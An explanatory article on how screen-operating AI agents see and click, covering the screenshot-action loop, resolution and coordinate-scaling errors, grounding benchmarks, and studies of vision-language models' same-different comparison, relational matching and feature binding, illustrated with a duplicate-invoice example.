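# Visual comparison and spatial errors in AI agents that operate computer screens: reliability, misclicks and oversight

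## What does an agent have to see before it can click?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software by taking in screenshots and returning clicks, keystrokes and scrolls, so it can work in programs designed for people. Its core is a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, including the coordinates of a click. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer models for this work, and developers use them to fill in forms, enter data and test websites.

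An agent that operates a computer screen has to judge visual relations, which are facts about two or more things in an image, such as which row an icon is in, whether two entries are the same, or what moved after the last click. These judgements matter because the agent acts on them. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small mistake in a chat usually remains text. In live software, the same mistake can delete a file or make an unintended transfer.

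### The loop

The model has no direct connection to the computer. A program that the developer supplies sits between the two and runs a cycle, which Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the reference page for developers who build on its Claude models, calls the agent loop. In detail it goes like this:

1. The program captures the screen and, if the picture is too large for the model, shrinks it.
2. The model divides the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that researchers call a visual token.
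3. The model processes the visual tokens together with the user's instruction and the record of earlier steps. Often it writes some intermediate reasoning, or chain-of-thought, before it answers.
4. The model writes an action, such as a left click at x = 405, y = 157.
5. The program converts those coordinates into a position on the real screen and performs the click.
6. The program captures the screen again, and the cycle starts over with the new picture.

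It ends when the model replies without asking for an action, or when the program reaches a limit on the number of steps.

The click in step 4 comes from OpenAI's developer guide, where the task is to type "penguin" into a search box. The model returns two actions at once, the click and then the typing. Anthropic's tool also allows such batches. The program runs the actions in order and sends back the results together, so the model receives no new picture until the batch is over, and the text goes into whatever field the click selected.

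*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the same loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. With the computer in state s, the agent receives an observation o, typically a screenshot, and chooses an action a, which moves the computer to a new state and produces a new observation. "Partially observable" means that o never contains all of s. For example, one window may cover another, or a list may continue below the edge of the screen. The observation may also be out of date because, as Chen and colleagues note, windows change independently of the agent, and a permission prompt can appear after the agent has formed its plan.

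The record in step 3 includes earlier screenshots, each of which takes up roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens by Anthropic's estimate. Once a request holds more than 20 images, a stricter size limit applies to all of them. On a long task, the developer must therefore shrink the screenshots or drop the old ones, and either choice removes information the agent might need to work out what has changed.

### Where a position can get lost

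Claude uses one visual token for each patch of 28 by 28 pixels. For models on the standard tier, Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* limits images to 1,568 pixels on the longest side and 1,568 tokens in total. A 1920×1080 screenshot would need 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens, so it has to shrink to 1456×819, which needs 52 × 30 = 1,560. Models on the high-resolution tier allow 4,784 tokens and can take the same screenshot at full size. OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels. For computer use it recommends the "original" detail setting, at which GPT-6 Astra accepts up to 30,000 patches. A 4K screenshot (3840×2160) needs only 8,160, so how much detail is lost to shrinking depends heavily on the model.

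When a screenshot is shrunk, small elements lose the most detail. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives the example of a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 4K screen. At 1280×720 it is about 5 pixels wide. It then covers about 4% of the area of a single patch, and the token for that patch has to represent the box, its tick and whatever surrounds them. For such cases, Anthropic's tool includes a zoom action that fetches one region of the screen at full resolution.

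Position errors can also arise in step 5, after the model has answered. Suppose a button sits at (1800, 1000) on a 1920×1080 screen. In the 1456×819 copy it is at about (1365, 758), and a model that locates it perfectly will return those numbers. If the program doesn't scale them back up, the click lands 435 pixels too far left and 242 too high. A subtler mistake is to assume that the picture shrank to 1568×882, as the limit on side length alone would suggest. The program then scales the click by the wrong factor and misses by about 129 pixels horizontally. Macs can cause a further scaling error, because their screenshots often have twice as many pixels in each direction as the coordinate system that places the mouse.

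Google's models instead give positions on a 1000 by 1000 grid, whatever the size of the screen, and the program converts them to pixels. On a 1440×900 screen, a click at (450, 120) on the grid becomes (648, 108) in pixels. On a 4K screen, one step of the grid is almost 4 pixels wide, which doesn't matter for a button but can matter for a 5-pixel drag handle.

Conversion errors of this kind come from the surrounding program, and a developer can fix them with a line of arithmetic. Anthropic's troubleshooting advice links clicks that are all offset in one direction to a scaling fault, and clicks that land in the right area but just miss to a small target or lost detail. It lists ambiguous instructions and similar-looking elements close by as the usual causes of clicks on the wrong element, and correct scaling fixes neither.

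### What counts as a hit

Researchers call the task of finding the point on a screenshot that an instruction refers to GUI grounding, after "graphical user interface". The usual score is simple. Human annotators draw a box around the target. If the box starts at (left, top) and has a given width and height, a click at (x, y) is a hit when

left ≤ x ≤ left + width and top ≤ y ≤ top + height.

Click accuracy is the share of test items with a hit, and the miss rate is the rest. A misclick is any click outside the element the agent should have clicked, whatever the cause. A click on empty background one pixel outside the right button scores the same as a click in the middle of the wrong button, although the first would usually do nothing and the second might delete a record.

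The best-known hard test of this kind is *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025). People recorded its screenshots during their normal work, using programs they had at least five years' experience with, such as Photoshop, AutoCAD, MATLAB and Excel. The test has 1,581 instructions, each with its own full-screen screenshot. At least two annotators reviewed every item and removed ambiguity, so that each instruction has exactly one target. The targets cover 0.07% of the screenshot on average, against 2.01% in the older ScreenSpot test. In a screenshot shrunk to 1456×819 pixels, a square target covering 0.07% of the area measures about 29 pixels a side, roughly the size of one of Claude's patches.

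ScreenSpot-Pro tests single clicks in isolation, so its scores do not measure how many whole tasks an agent would finish. OSWorld tests whole tasks. Xie and colleagues set up 369 of them on a working Ubuntu desktop inside a virtual machine, with a browser, an office suite, an email program and other common software. At the end of each task, a script written for it checks the result, such as whether the right cookies are gone or the spreadsheet holds the right values. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, and the agent should declare failure on those. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, points out that intermediate steps do not affect the score. An agent that clicks the wrong thing, notices and undoes it can still get full marks, so an OSWorld score is not a count of misclicks.

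Several tests now share the name OSWorld, and their scores are not comparable. XLANG Lab, the group behind the benchmark, released a corrected version in July 2025 (*Introducing OSWorld-Verified*). A new, much harder version followed in June 2026. According to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), agents need more than 250 steps per task on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the first version. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and Epoch AI describes the grading as a long list of weighted checkpoints rather than a single pass or fail.

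### A table of invoices

Neither benchmark measures the judgements about relations separately, but a made-up example can show what they involve. An accounts clerk asks an agent to check the following list and, if the firm has entered any invoice twice, delete the later entry.

| Number | Supplier | Entered | Amount | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4471 | Brandt Logistics | 3 March | 1,240.00 | 🗑 |
| 4518 | Harlow Print | 5 March | 386.50 | 🗑 |
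| 4581 | Harlow Print | 5 March | 386.50 | 🗑 |
| 4602 | Osei Catering | 9 March | 912.00 | 🗑 |
| 4518 | Harlow Print | 12 March | 386.50 | 🗑 |

The agent first has to *compare* rows. The second and third rows look most alike because they share a supplier, a date and an amount, but they are separate invoices whose numbers differ by two swapped digits. The real duplicate of the second row is the fifth, which has a different date. So the agent has to judge whether rows have the same invoice number, supplier and amount, even if their dates differ. If it relied on overall resemblance, it would choose the wrong pair.

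Next the agent has to *align* a Delete icon with the row it has chosen. The five icons are identical and sit in one column, so only their vertical position distinguishes them. If the rows are 32 pixels tall on a 1920×1080 display, they are about 24 pixels tall in the 1456×819 copy. That is less than the height of a patch, so a single patch can straddle two rows. A click 24 pixels too high in that copy lands squarely on the Delete icon in the Osei Catering row.

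Then the list may move, and the agent has to *track* the row. Suppose it clicks the Amount heading to group equal sums. The three Harlow rows move to the top, and Brandt Logistics is now at the bottom, where the duplicate was. A click at the old coordinates deletes a genuine invoice for 1,240.00. The agent could make this mistake by returning the sort click and the delete click in one batch. Deleting a row also shifts everything below it, so the next target's position changes even without sorting.

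To click correctly, an agent has to recognise the elements on the screen and also know where each one is and which ones belong together. Suppose a model produces a perfect inventory of the table: five Delete icons, "4518" twice, "Harlow Print" three times, and so on. If the last two rows are swapped, the inventory stays the same, but the correct click moves up by one row. Any rule based only on the inventory would make the agent click in the same place both times, so one of the clicks would be wrong. Comparison has the same problem. Two suppliers can both use the number 4518, so a model that finds it twice can't tell whether the two entries match until it knows which supplier's name is beside each.

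Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction for single clicks in *GUI-Perturbed*. They say grounding requires visual alignment (recognising what an element looks like), functional alignment (identifying what it does) and geometric alignment (working out where it lies relative to others). A model can recognise a bin icon and its function without identifying which invoice it deletes. The paper also separates direct instructions, which name the target ("Click on 'Submit' button"), from relational instructions, which locate it by a neighbour ("the button above 'Email'"). The clerk's request doesn't mention a button, so the agent has to work out the relational instruction itself.

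ScreenSpot-Pro cannot test tracking and requires little comparison, because it uses single images with unambiguous targets. An OSWorld task may well involve all three demands, but the final score combines them with planning, knowledge of the software and every other skill the task requires.

### What an agent can use besides pixels

Much of this difficulty disappears if the agent can read the structure behind the screenshot. Operating systems and browsers expose an accessibility tree, a structured list of interface elements that exists mainly for screen readers. A program can also search a web page's code. In a well-built invoice list, that code places each Delete button inside its row and gives the row an identifier that stays the same when the list is sorted. A short script can compare the invoice numbers character by character and press the button in the matching row. The software running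 the agent can use the same data to check a click.

Vendors increasingly support this. Anthropic offers a separate browser tool that reads and acts on the page itself, and OpenAI describes tools that select an element by a locator (a search expression for the page code) instead of by coordinates. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends that the model write code to operate the interface. Some agents also get a command line. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) adds one to the mouse and keyboard for OSWorld 2.0 so that the agent can inspect files and run scripts, but the main official baselines typically use only the graphical interface.

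Screenshots are still widely used, largely because mouse and keyboard work on almost any visible interface, while structured data depends on what each program exposes. A remote desktop session may reach the agent only as a picture, and a chart on a web page may have no separate elements in the code. Chen and colleagues describe the field as split, with page code or accessibility data identifying elements precisely in some environments and screenshots dominating in others. Where structured data does exist, it can be a very long text for a model to process.

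An agent that writes code may still need screenshots. In OpenAI's desktop example, the model writes Python that moves the mouse with a library called PyAutoGUI, and it is told to use screenshot coordinates. In the company's browser example, the model can search the page code but is still asked to inspect a screenshot before acting and check the screen after a short group of actions. Screenshots can also be incomplete. Anthropic notes that some dropdown menus belong to the operating system and don't appear in browser screenshots, so an agent that relies on those screenshots can't see the menus it needs to click.

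## Can current models tell whether two things are the same or different?

An agent that has only a screenshot must judge from the pixels whether two entries match. This is a same-different judgement, a decision about whether two things in view are identical or match in some stated respect. The strongest models almost always recognise exact copies shown as a pair. They are less reliable when one copy is rotated, and some smaller models fail at versions of the task that a person would find no harder.

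### From convolutional networks to transformers

Three-month-old infants and honeybees can learn to tell a matching pair from a non-matching one, as Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) note in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*. Artificial neural networks had surprising trouble with it. In the 2010s the usual design for image recognition was the convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across a picture to detect features such as edges. Kim, Ricci and Serre reported in 2018 that these networks struggled to learn the task. In 2022 Puebla and Bowers found that the networks could learn it for the types of shape in their training data but did much worse on other types. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) write in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* that this work led to the tentative conclusion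 that the design itself might be unsuited to abstract relations.

Their own experiment suggests that the training method was at least partly responsible. They used small convolutional networks and ten versions of the task, each with its own type of shape. Ordinary training looks for one set of weights φ that minimises the total error L over all versions t:

Σₜ Lₜ(φ)

Trained this way, the networks mostly stayed at about 50%, the score for guessing. Gupta and colleagues then switched to meta-learning, which looks for starting weights θ that give a low error after a small step of learning on any one version:

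Σₜ Lₜ(θ − α∇Lₜ(θ))

Here α is the step size, and the gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the error rises. The training data stayed the same. When the researchers trained a six-layer network without one type of shape and then tested it on that type, it scored about 95% or more for all but three types.

Pretraining on photographs also helps. Tartaglini and colleagues tested a convolutional network and a vision transformer, a newer design in which every patch of an image can draw on information from every other patch. Both stayed at chance when trained from scratch on squiggles (random closed curves). The researchers then took a transformer that had already learned to match pictures with captions (a method called CLIP) and trained it further on squiggles. It scored 99.6% on new squiggles and averaged 97.8% on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographed objects. When they trained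 the same transformer on photographed objects instead, it scored 100% on new photographs but 50%, which is chance, on squiggles.

The likely reason is that these networks compare colour or texture whenever they can, and learn to compare shape only if the training images contain no other useful cue. Rows in a business program often share a font and a colour and differ only in the shapes of a few characters, so this tendency could lead a model to confuse one row with another.

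In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) studied how the successful transformers tell whether two objects are the same. They examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one image patch to another. In several pretrained transformers, but not all, most heads in the early layers link patches within one object, while heads in deeper layers link the first object to the second. These networks encode each object and then compare the results. A fault at either stage can stop a network from learning a general solution.

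All of these networks were trained specifically for this task and could answer only "same" or "different". A computer-use agent's vision-language model receives its question in words and must rely on its general training.

### Identical and rotated characters

In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) tested six vision-language models on same-or-different questions: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of Alibaba's Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. They mainly used 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 scripts, including rare ones such as Glagolitic. In one test, the model saw either two exact copies of a character or two different characters, and had to say whether they were the same. In another, the second image showed a character turned by 10 to 90 degrees, and the model had to say whether rotating the first image could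 produce it.

| Model | Exact copies recognised | Rotated copies recognised | Different characters rejected in the rotation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 70.2% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 55.1% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.3% | 13.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100% | 2.1% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 99.4% | 13.6% | 94.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.8% | 2.0% | 99.5% |

Only Qwen2.5-VL-7B had trouble with exact copies. It called more than a third of the identical pairs different, though it made no mistakes on printed English letters. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro erred only by calling different characters the same, in 2.5% and 6.7% of cases respectively. This is the more dangerous mistake for an agent that deletes duplicate invoices, because a false match leads it to delete an invoice that isn't a duplicate.

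In the rotation test, the Qwen models answered "no" to almost everything. Qwen3-VL-8B recognised every exact copy but only about one rotated copy in fifty. GPT-5.2 found the most rotated copies, but it also called nearly a fifth of the non-matching pairs matches.

Qiu and colleagues argue that the models rely on familiar content instead of geometry. Some of their results fit this explanation well, with GPT-5.2 recognising 99% of rotated photographs and 85% of rotated sketches. The results for letters fit less well. GPT-5.2 recognised only 53% of rotated printed English letters, a lower share than in the 50 mostly less familiar scripts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro also did worse on handwritten English (37%) than on those scripts. Familiarity is probably only part of the explanation.

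Better prompts helped the models recognize rotated characters as the same, but made them worse at rejecting different ones. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5.2 recognized 85% of rotated Malayalam characters, up from 34%, and its accuracy on different characters fell by only about two points. With a grid of characters at four angles, Qwen3-VL-30B went from 2% to 87%, but most of its gain came from answering "yes" more often, and it then rejected just 23% of the different characters.

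Agents seldom need to match rotated symbols. On many screens, an arrowhead pointing right marks a closed section and the same arrowhead pointing down marks an open one, so an agent should treat the two as different. Size changes matter more, since one icon can appear large in a toolbar and small in a menu. When Qiu and colleagues shrank the second character to between 10% and 90% of its original size, all six models scored above 95% on English letters but between 74% and 83% on the 50 scripts.

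### Same objects or same pattern?

Two things can also be alike in one way and different in another, like the Harlow Print rows in the invoice list. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) studied which kind of similarity a model uses when the instructions don't specify which. They adapted relational match-to-sample, a test from developmental psychology.

The test gives the model two sample pictures with the same label, such as "XXX", and the model must choose which of two other pictures is also a XXX. For example, the first sample might show blue circles in the order small, large, small, and the second might show red triangles in the same order. One candidate, the relational match, shows green squares in that order too. The other, the object match, reuses a blue circle and red triangles from the samples but breaks the size pattern.

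Each object in the test has one of three colours, three sizes and three shapes. With three objects in a picture, the sequence of colours follows one of five patterns: AAA, AAB, ABA, ABB or ABC. The sizes do the same, so small, large, small is ABA. The relation in a picture x is the pair

R(x) = (colour pattern, size pattern),

which gives 5 × 5 = 25 possible relations. Both samples have the same R. The relational match has that R too, but a new shape and, where possible, new colours and sizes. The object match has a different R, and every object in it comes from the samples. Minegishi and colleagues ran 729 such trials, each with the candidates in both orders to cancel out any liking for the letter A.

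Neither choice is wrong, since the made-up word could refer to either kind of likeness, so Minegishi and colleagues treat the share of relational choices as a measure of bias, not accuracy. Adults tend to choose the relational match, and young children the object match. A share near 0% would mean that a model consistently chooses the object match. A share near 50% can mean that it has no consistent criterion, which seems to be the case for the smallest open models.

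The table gives this share for some of the models, first when they had to answer directly and then when they were invited to use chain-of-thought. Gemma is Google's family of open models, and InternVL is another open family. The last column comes from a harder version of the test, in which the samples have only the number of objects in common.

| Model | Same pattern, direct answer | Same pattern, with chain-of-thought | Same number, direct answer |
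|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 99.8% | 82.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 93.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5% | 99.9% | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.2% | 83.4% | – |
| InternVL3-38B | 100% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 99.7% | 100% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.3% | 85.3% | 93.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 28.9% | 51.7% | 25.8% |

Results differ more between large and small models than between companies. GPT-5.4 chose the shared pattern every time, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini chose the familiar objects in about two trials out of three. Written reasoning led both GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to choose the shared pattern much more often, and in that reasoning the models name the pattern before they look at the candidates. The Qwen models showed no such gain, and some did slightly worse with reasoning.

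A high score on the pattern test does not guarantee a high score on the number test. If the samples are three red squares and three blue triangles, the relational match might be three green circles and the object match five red squares, so a model has to count to choose the circles. Gemma-4-26B fell from nearly 100% on patterns to 57% on numbers, and GPT-5.4 fell to 82.5%. These scores still measure preferences, because "XXX" could just as well mean something with red squares in it, but the models' preference for relations was less consistent than in the easier pattern test.

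Minegishi and colleagues also added visual noise by making small random changes to each object's colour and size. Under the strongest noise, Gemma-4-26B dropped from about 100% to 92%, and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B from about 75% to 50%. Gemini 3.1 Flash, one of the few closed models in this part of the study, dropped from 99% to 86%. Some of the loss may reflect harder pictures, since at the highest setting a green object can look almost yellow. In a separate run, the researchers varied only the sizes and kept every object within its category, and Gemma-4-E4B still fell from 78% to 69%.

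The researchers then examined how the open models make this choice by taking one vector per picture at each layer and checking which pictures had similar vectors. In the early layers of Qwen3.5-9B, pictures with the same objects have similar vectors, but from about 30% of the way through the network, pictures with the same pattern do instead. This switch happens later in Qwen3.5-4B, at around 45%, and never happens in the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B.

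In Gemma-4-26B, a handful of late attention heads carry most of the pattern signal. When the model answered directly, switching off the strongest three cut the share of relational answers from 100% to 50%, but with chain-of-thought the share was 100% even with those heads off. The model evidently finds the pattern another way when it reasons in writing. An agent that writes out its reasoning before a click may therefore judge sameness differently from the same model answering at once, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

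### Information that never reaches the answer

The relational test doesn't show what happens when a question has only one right answer and a model misses it. *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) traced such errors through several open models. Each question uses two images. The first contains four squiggles, one marked "Ref". The second contains the same four squiggles in new positions, labelled A to D, and the model has to say which one is a copy of Ref. All four candidates also appear in the first image, so the model can't find the answer just by recognising a familiar shape.

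Qwen3-VL-8B scored 41%, compared with 25% for guessing. Zhang then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal states to test what information they contain. Reading only the position from which the model produces its answer, the probe picked the right letter 64% of the time. The model's habit of favouring certain letters does not explain the gap between the probe and the model's answers, which was still 21 points after correcting for it. Earlier work had suggested that models struggle mainly with shapes they have no word for, but the gap was about as large for shapes with ordinary names. With these nameable shapes, Qwen3-VL-8B could usually name the marked shape and could always find the letter of a named shape, but it answered the combined question correctly only 63% of the time.

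The result of the comparison is present at the answer position, but the model's output does not depend on it. Zhang removed the signal that the probe was reading, and in another run amplified it up to four times. Neither change moved the model's accuracy by more than 0.2 points. Some other process produces the 41%, so it would be too strong to conclude that the model knows the answer and withholds it.

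Models fail earlier in processing when they have to match corresponding points on two different objects of the same category, such as the same ear on two cats. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 44% on this task, and this time the probe at the answer position did no better. The visual tokens did contain the information, since a readout from the relevant image regions beat the answer-position probe by 16 points in Qwen3-VL-8B and by 26 in InternVL3.5-8B. The comparison of corresponding parts is therefore weak, and its result never reaches the answer position. With exact copies, the result does reach that position and is lost afterwards.

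Finding the same physical point in two views of one scene falls between these two. Qwen3-VL-8B did this correctly 77% of the time.

These models encode each image separately, so they can compare two images only in the language part of the model, where tokens of the second image attend to tokens of the first. Zhang found a small set of attention heads that do this, 32 in Qwen3-VL-8B and 16 in InternVL3.5-8B. Zhang then spread these heads' attention evenly across the first image or shuffled it, keeping the total unchanged. Accuracy fell by 17 to 22 points on squiggles and by 15 to 32 on views of the same scene. Doing the same to other sets of heads lowered accuracy by at most 7 points.

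Extra markers can easily mislead the attention heads, which respond first to whatever is marked in the first image and only then to how similar the content is. In one example, Zhang added unlabelled markers to the first image at the places that matched the wrong options. The attention from one wrong option shifted from Ref to the new marker at its matching place, and the model switched its answer to that option. A screen full of badges and highlighted rows might have a similar effect, but the study did not test this.

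Zhang next tried to repair the comparison by training only these heads, about 0.02% of the model's parameters, on 2,000 questions about corresponding parts. As controls, other runs trained randomly chosen heads in the same layers or made small adjustments in every layer.

| Model and training | Corresponding parts | Copied squiggles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 43.0% | 41.4% |
| comparison heads only | 71.2% | 55.1% |
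| random heads | 67.7% | 45.1% |
| all layers | 79.2% | 40.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, untrained | 35.4% | 52.6% |
| comparison heads only | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| random heads | 58.4% | 47.4% |
| all layers | 72.8% | 49.2% |

The repair improves results on corresponding parts by 28 and 25 points, and it also helps with views of the same scene. But adjusting random heads helped nearly as much. Choosing the right heads added only 3.6 points in Qwen3-VL-8B and 2.1 in InternVL3.5-8B, and adjusting every layer beat both approaches. Zhang found better evidence that these heads matter by copying only their attention patterns from the model with every layer adjusted into the untrained one. This recovered about a third to a half of the gain in Qwen3-VL-8B and a fifth to a third in InternVL3.5-8B.

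The last column suggests that training may not improve visual comparison in general. Training on corresponding parts raised squiggle-matching scores in Qwen3-VL-8B but cut them by 16 points in InternVL3.5-8B, where the same heads had been helping with exact copies. None of these tasks involves clicking, so they don't show whether training can reduce wrong clicks.

Probing requires access to a model's internal states, which the makers of closed models don't provide, and Zhang tested no closed models. The squiggle result is therefore firm only for open models with about 8 billion parameters. Qwen3-VL-32B already reached the ceiling on the nameable shapes, so much larger models may not share the weakness. The task also uses two separate images, whereas two rows in one screenshot go through the image encoder together, so part of the comparison could happen in the encoder. Screenshots from before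 and after a click are separate images, and *VDiff-Bench* (Wan, Zheng and Chang, 2026) reports uneven results on spotting changes between similar pictures.

### Product listings and the newest models

Among tests of more recent closed models, *PURE* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to an agent's office work. It tested ten models with questions about pairs of online shopping listings. Two listings match at the base level if they show the same design, even in different colours. They match at the variant level only if attributes such as colour and size also agree. As with the invoices, whether an answer is right depends on a rule about which differences count.

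In one task, models judge whether two images show the same variant. All ten did fairly well, scoring from 77% for the smallest Qwen model to 96% for Qwen3.8-Max, with Claude Opus 5 at 94%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 92% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 91%. Models found it much harder to locate the visual difference that matters or to rule one out. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 82%, GPT-5.6 Sol 80%, Claude Opus 5 59% and one of the open Qwen models 10%. All the models struggled to apply the rules to a whole pair of listings at the variant level. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest, at 68%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54%.

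These percentages are a poor guide to how often the models would err on ordinary listings. You et al. built the questions from pairs that two automatic matching systems had both got wrong, so easy cases are largely missing. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions, which may have given the related Gemini 3.8 Flash some advantage, although models from three companies screened them and two human experts reviewed them. The gap between tasks is more informative than the scores. Claude Opus 5 is much better at saying whether two pictures match than at saying where they differ, which an agent must do to explain a mismatch to a clerk.

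In these studies, the larger closed models recognise exact copies and repeated patterns but have fairly specific weaknesses. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were unreliable on rotated characters, GPT-5.4 did not consistently match by number, and newer models make mistakes when they have to pinpoint a difference or apply a detailed rule about what counts as the same. Small models have broader problems. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 judge by surface resemblance unless they reason in writing first, and open models of around 8 billion parameters can fail to pick out an exact copy from four candidates. A developer who runs an agent on a smaller, cheaper model can't assume that the larger model's results apply.

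Tests of the newest models mostly measure skills related to same-different comparison, not the comparison itself. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, among others, on 13 kinds of visual task. These included counting, reading text and spatial relations, but no same-different test. GPT-6.1 Terra averaged 87% on the 11 kinds that the researchers scored. It predicted that it would do worst at finding small details in high-resolution images but got 94% of those right, so asking it where it is weak would not have helped. In *CueClash* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 84 to 86% on three-dimensional relations between objects, at a low reasoning setting. Good scores on counting or depth don't establish that a model can tell invoice 4518 from 4581, and the results for GPT-5.6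 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are only a loose guide to how their successors perform.

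## Why can a model recognise every shape and still get the arrangement wrong?

A model can name every object in a picture and still get wrong which colour goes with which shape, or where each object is. When several objects are in view, an observer has to match each feature to the object it belongs to, which cognitive scientists call the binding problem. An agent can therefore identify every item in the invoice list correctly and still pick the wrong row.

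### Shared features

The problem comes from an otherwise efficient way of representing things. Suppose a model has to deal with eight colours and eight shapes. It could keep a separate code for each of the 64 combinations, but then nothing it learned about red triangles would carry over to red circles. With 16 shared codes, one per colour and one per shape, it can apply what it knows about red to anything red. But if it simply added up the codes in a scene, a red square next to a blue circle would give

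(red + square) + (blue + circle),

and a blue square next to a red circle would give exactly the same sum. Multiplying the codes within each object before adding keeps the two scenes apart:

red × square + blue × circle ≠ blue × square + red × circle.

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) reports that the single vector an image encoder uses to summarise a whole picture contains less than half of the binding information. The binding information it does contain is largely quadratic, as expected from products like these.

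People keep track of which colour belongs to which shape by attending to objects one at a time. When they have to answer too quickly for that, they sometimes report a red square in a picture that contains only a green square and a red circle. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, found a similar weakness in four models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The models always found a green circle among red circles, even with 50 objects in view, because colour alone was enough to identify it. Finding a green L among red Ls and green Ts requires combining colour and letter. On that task, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as the number grew.

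Those models are long out of date, but later work suggests how such errors arise. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that vision-language models bind features through internal position markers that work the same way for any object, and traced binding errors to failures of these markers. Haputhanthri and Campbell (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, trained models to point to objects one by one with explicit coordinates, which eliminated binding errors on their new tasks. If models use position to bind an object's features, a model that represents positions imprecisely will probably also assign features to the wrong objects.

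### Grids of characters and grids of squares

*Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (Levental, 2026) tested how well models read position in images that contained almost nothing else. It used two images of each of fifteen 15-by-15 grids, in which between 24 and 94 of the 225 cells were filled. One image showed each empty cell as a full stop and each filled cell as a #. The other showed them as white and black squares without gridlines, so neighbouring black squares merged. Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Thinking had to transcribe the grids without running code. Both versions were pictures, so the characters went through the image encoder, as the squares did.

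Plain accuracy is a poor score for this task. In the emptiest grid, a transcription with no filled cells at all would get 89% of the cells right. Levental therefore relied mainly on F1, which combines precision P (the share of the cells marked as filled that really are filled) and recall R (the share of the filled cells that the model marked):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect transcription scores 100%, and F1 is low if either P or R is low.

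| Model | F1, characters | F1, squares | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 53.8 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 84.0% | 39.2% | 44.8 |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 62.8% | 28.7% | 34.1 |

The scores for squares are close to what guessing would produce. The average grid had about 60 filled cells. Claude marked about 45 cells and got about 16 right, while 45 random marks would get about 12 right. In the dense grids, ChatGPT instead marked far too many cells, and Gemini drew repeated L-shapes unrelated to the picture, although it was the best of the three on sparse grids.

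Adding gridlines to show the borders between merged squares raised Claude's F1 only from 29.6% to 32.6%, so the lack of visible borders doesn't seem to be the main difficulty. Printing a small "1" or "0" inside each square helped much more. On the three grids Levental tried this with, Claude reached about 80% and Gemini 86%, while ChatGPT reached only 51%. Levental's explanation is that the models behave as if they locate things mainly by reading, and can place anything that isn't text only roughly.

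The gap is too large to dismiss, but its exact size is uncertain. Levental ran each condition once, through the companies' public chat websites, which may resize images. A second Gemini run did worse than the one in the table.

Newer models are much better at a related task. In *Lost in the Grid*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for the row and column of a marked cell on boards from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 97.0% of the time and GPT-6.1 89.7%, while all five open models stayed below 30%. Adding row and column numbers along the border raised GPT-6.1's accuracy to 97.9% and that of the open Qwen3-VL-32B from 29.6% to 88.8%. So Qwen3-VL-32B could usually find the marked cell, but usually couldn't work out its row and column without the numbers. Locating one cell is easier than transcribing 225, so these results don't show that GPT-6.1 would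 pass Levental's test, but they suggest that near-random placement is a problem of older or smaller models.

### Counting one kind of shape

To count the triangles in a mixed scene, a model has to recognise each triangle and keep track of which ones it has already counted. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reference Gap*, tried to separate these two demands. They drew 200 scenes with an average of 19 outlined shapes each, from 11 classes such as squares, right triangles and ellipses. Claude Opus 4.7 counted all the shapes correctly in 96.5% of the scenes. Given a single shape cut out of a scene, it correctly judged whether the shape belonged to a named class 95.9% of the time. Yet it counted the shapes of one class correctly in only 72.0% of the scenes.

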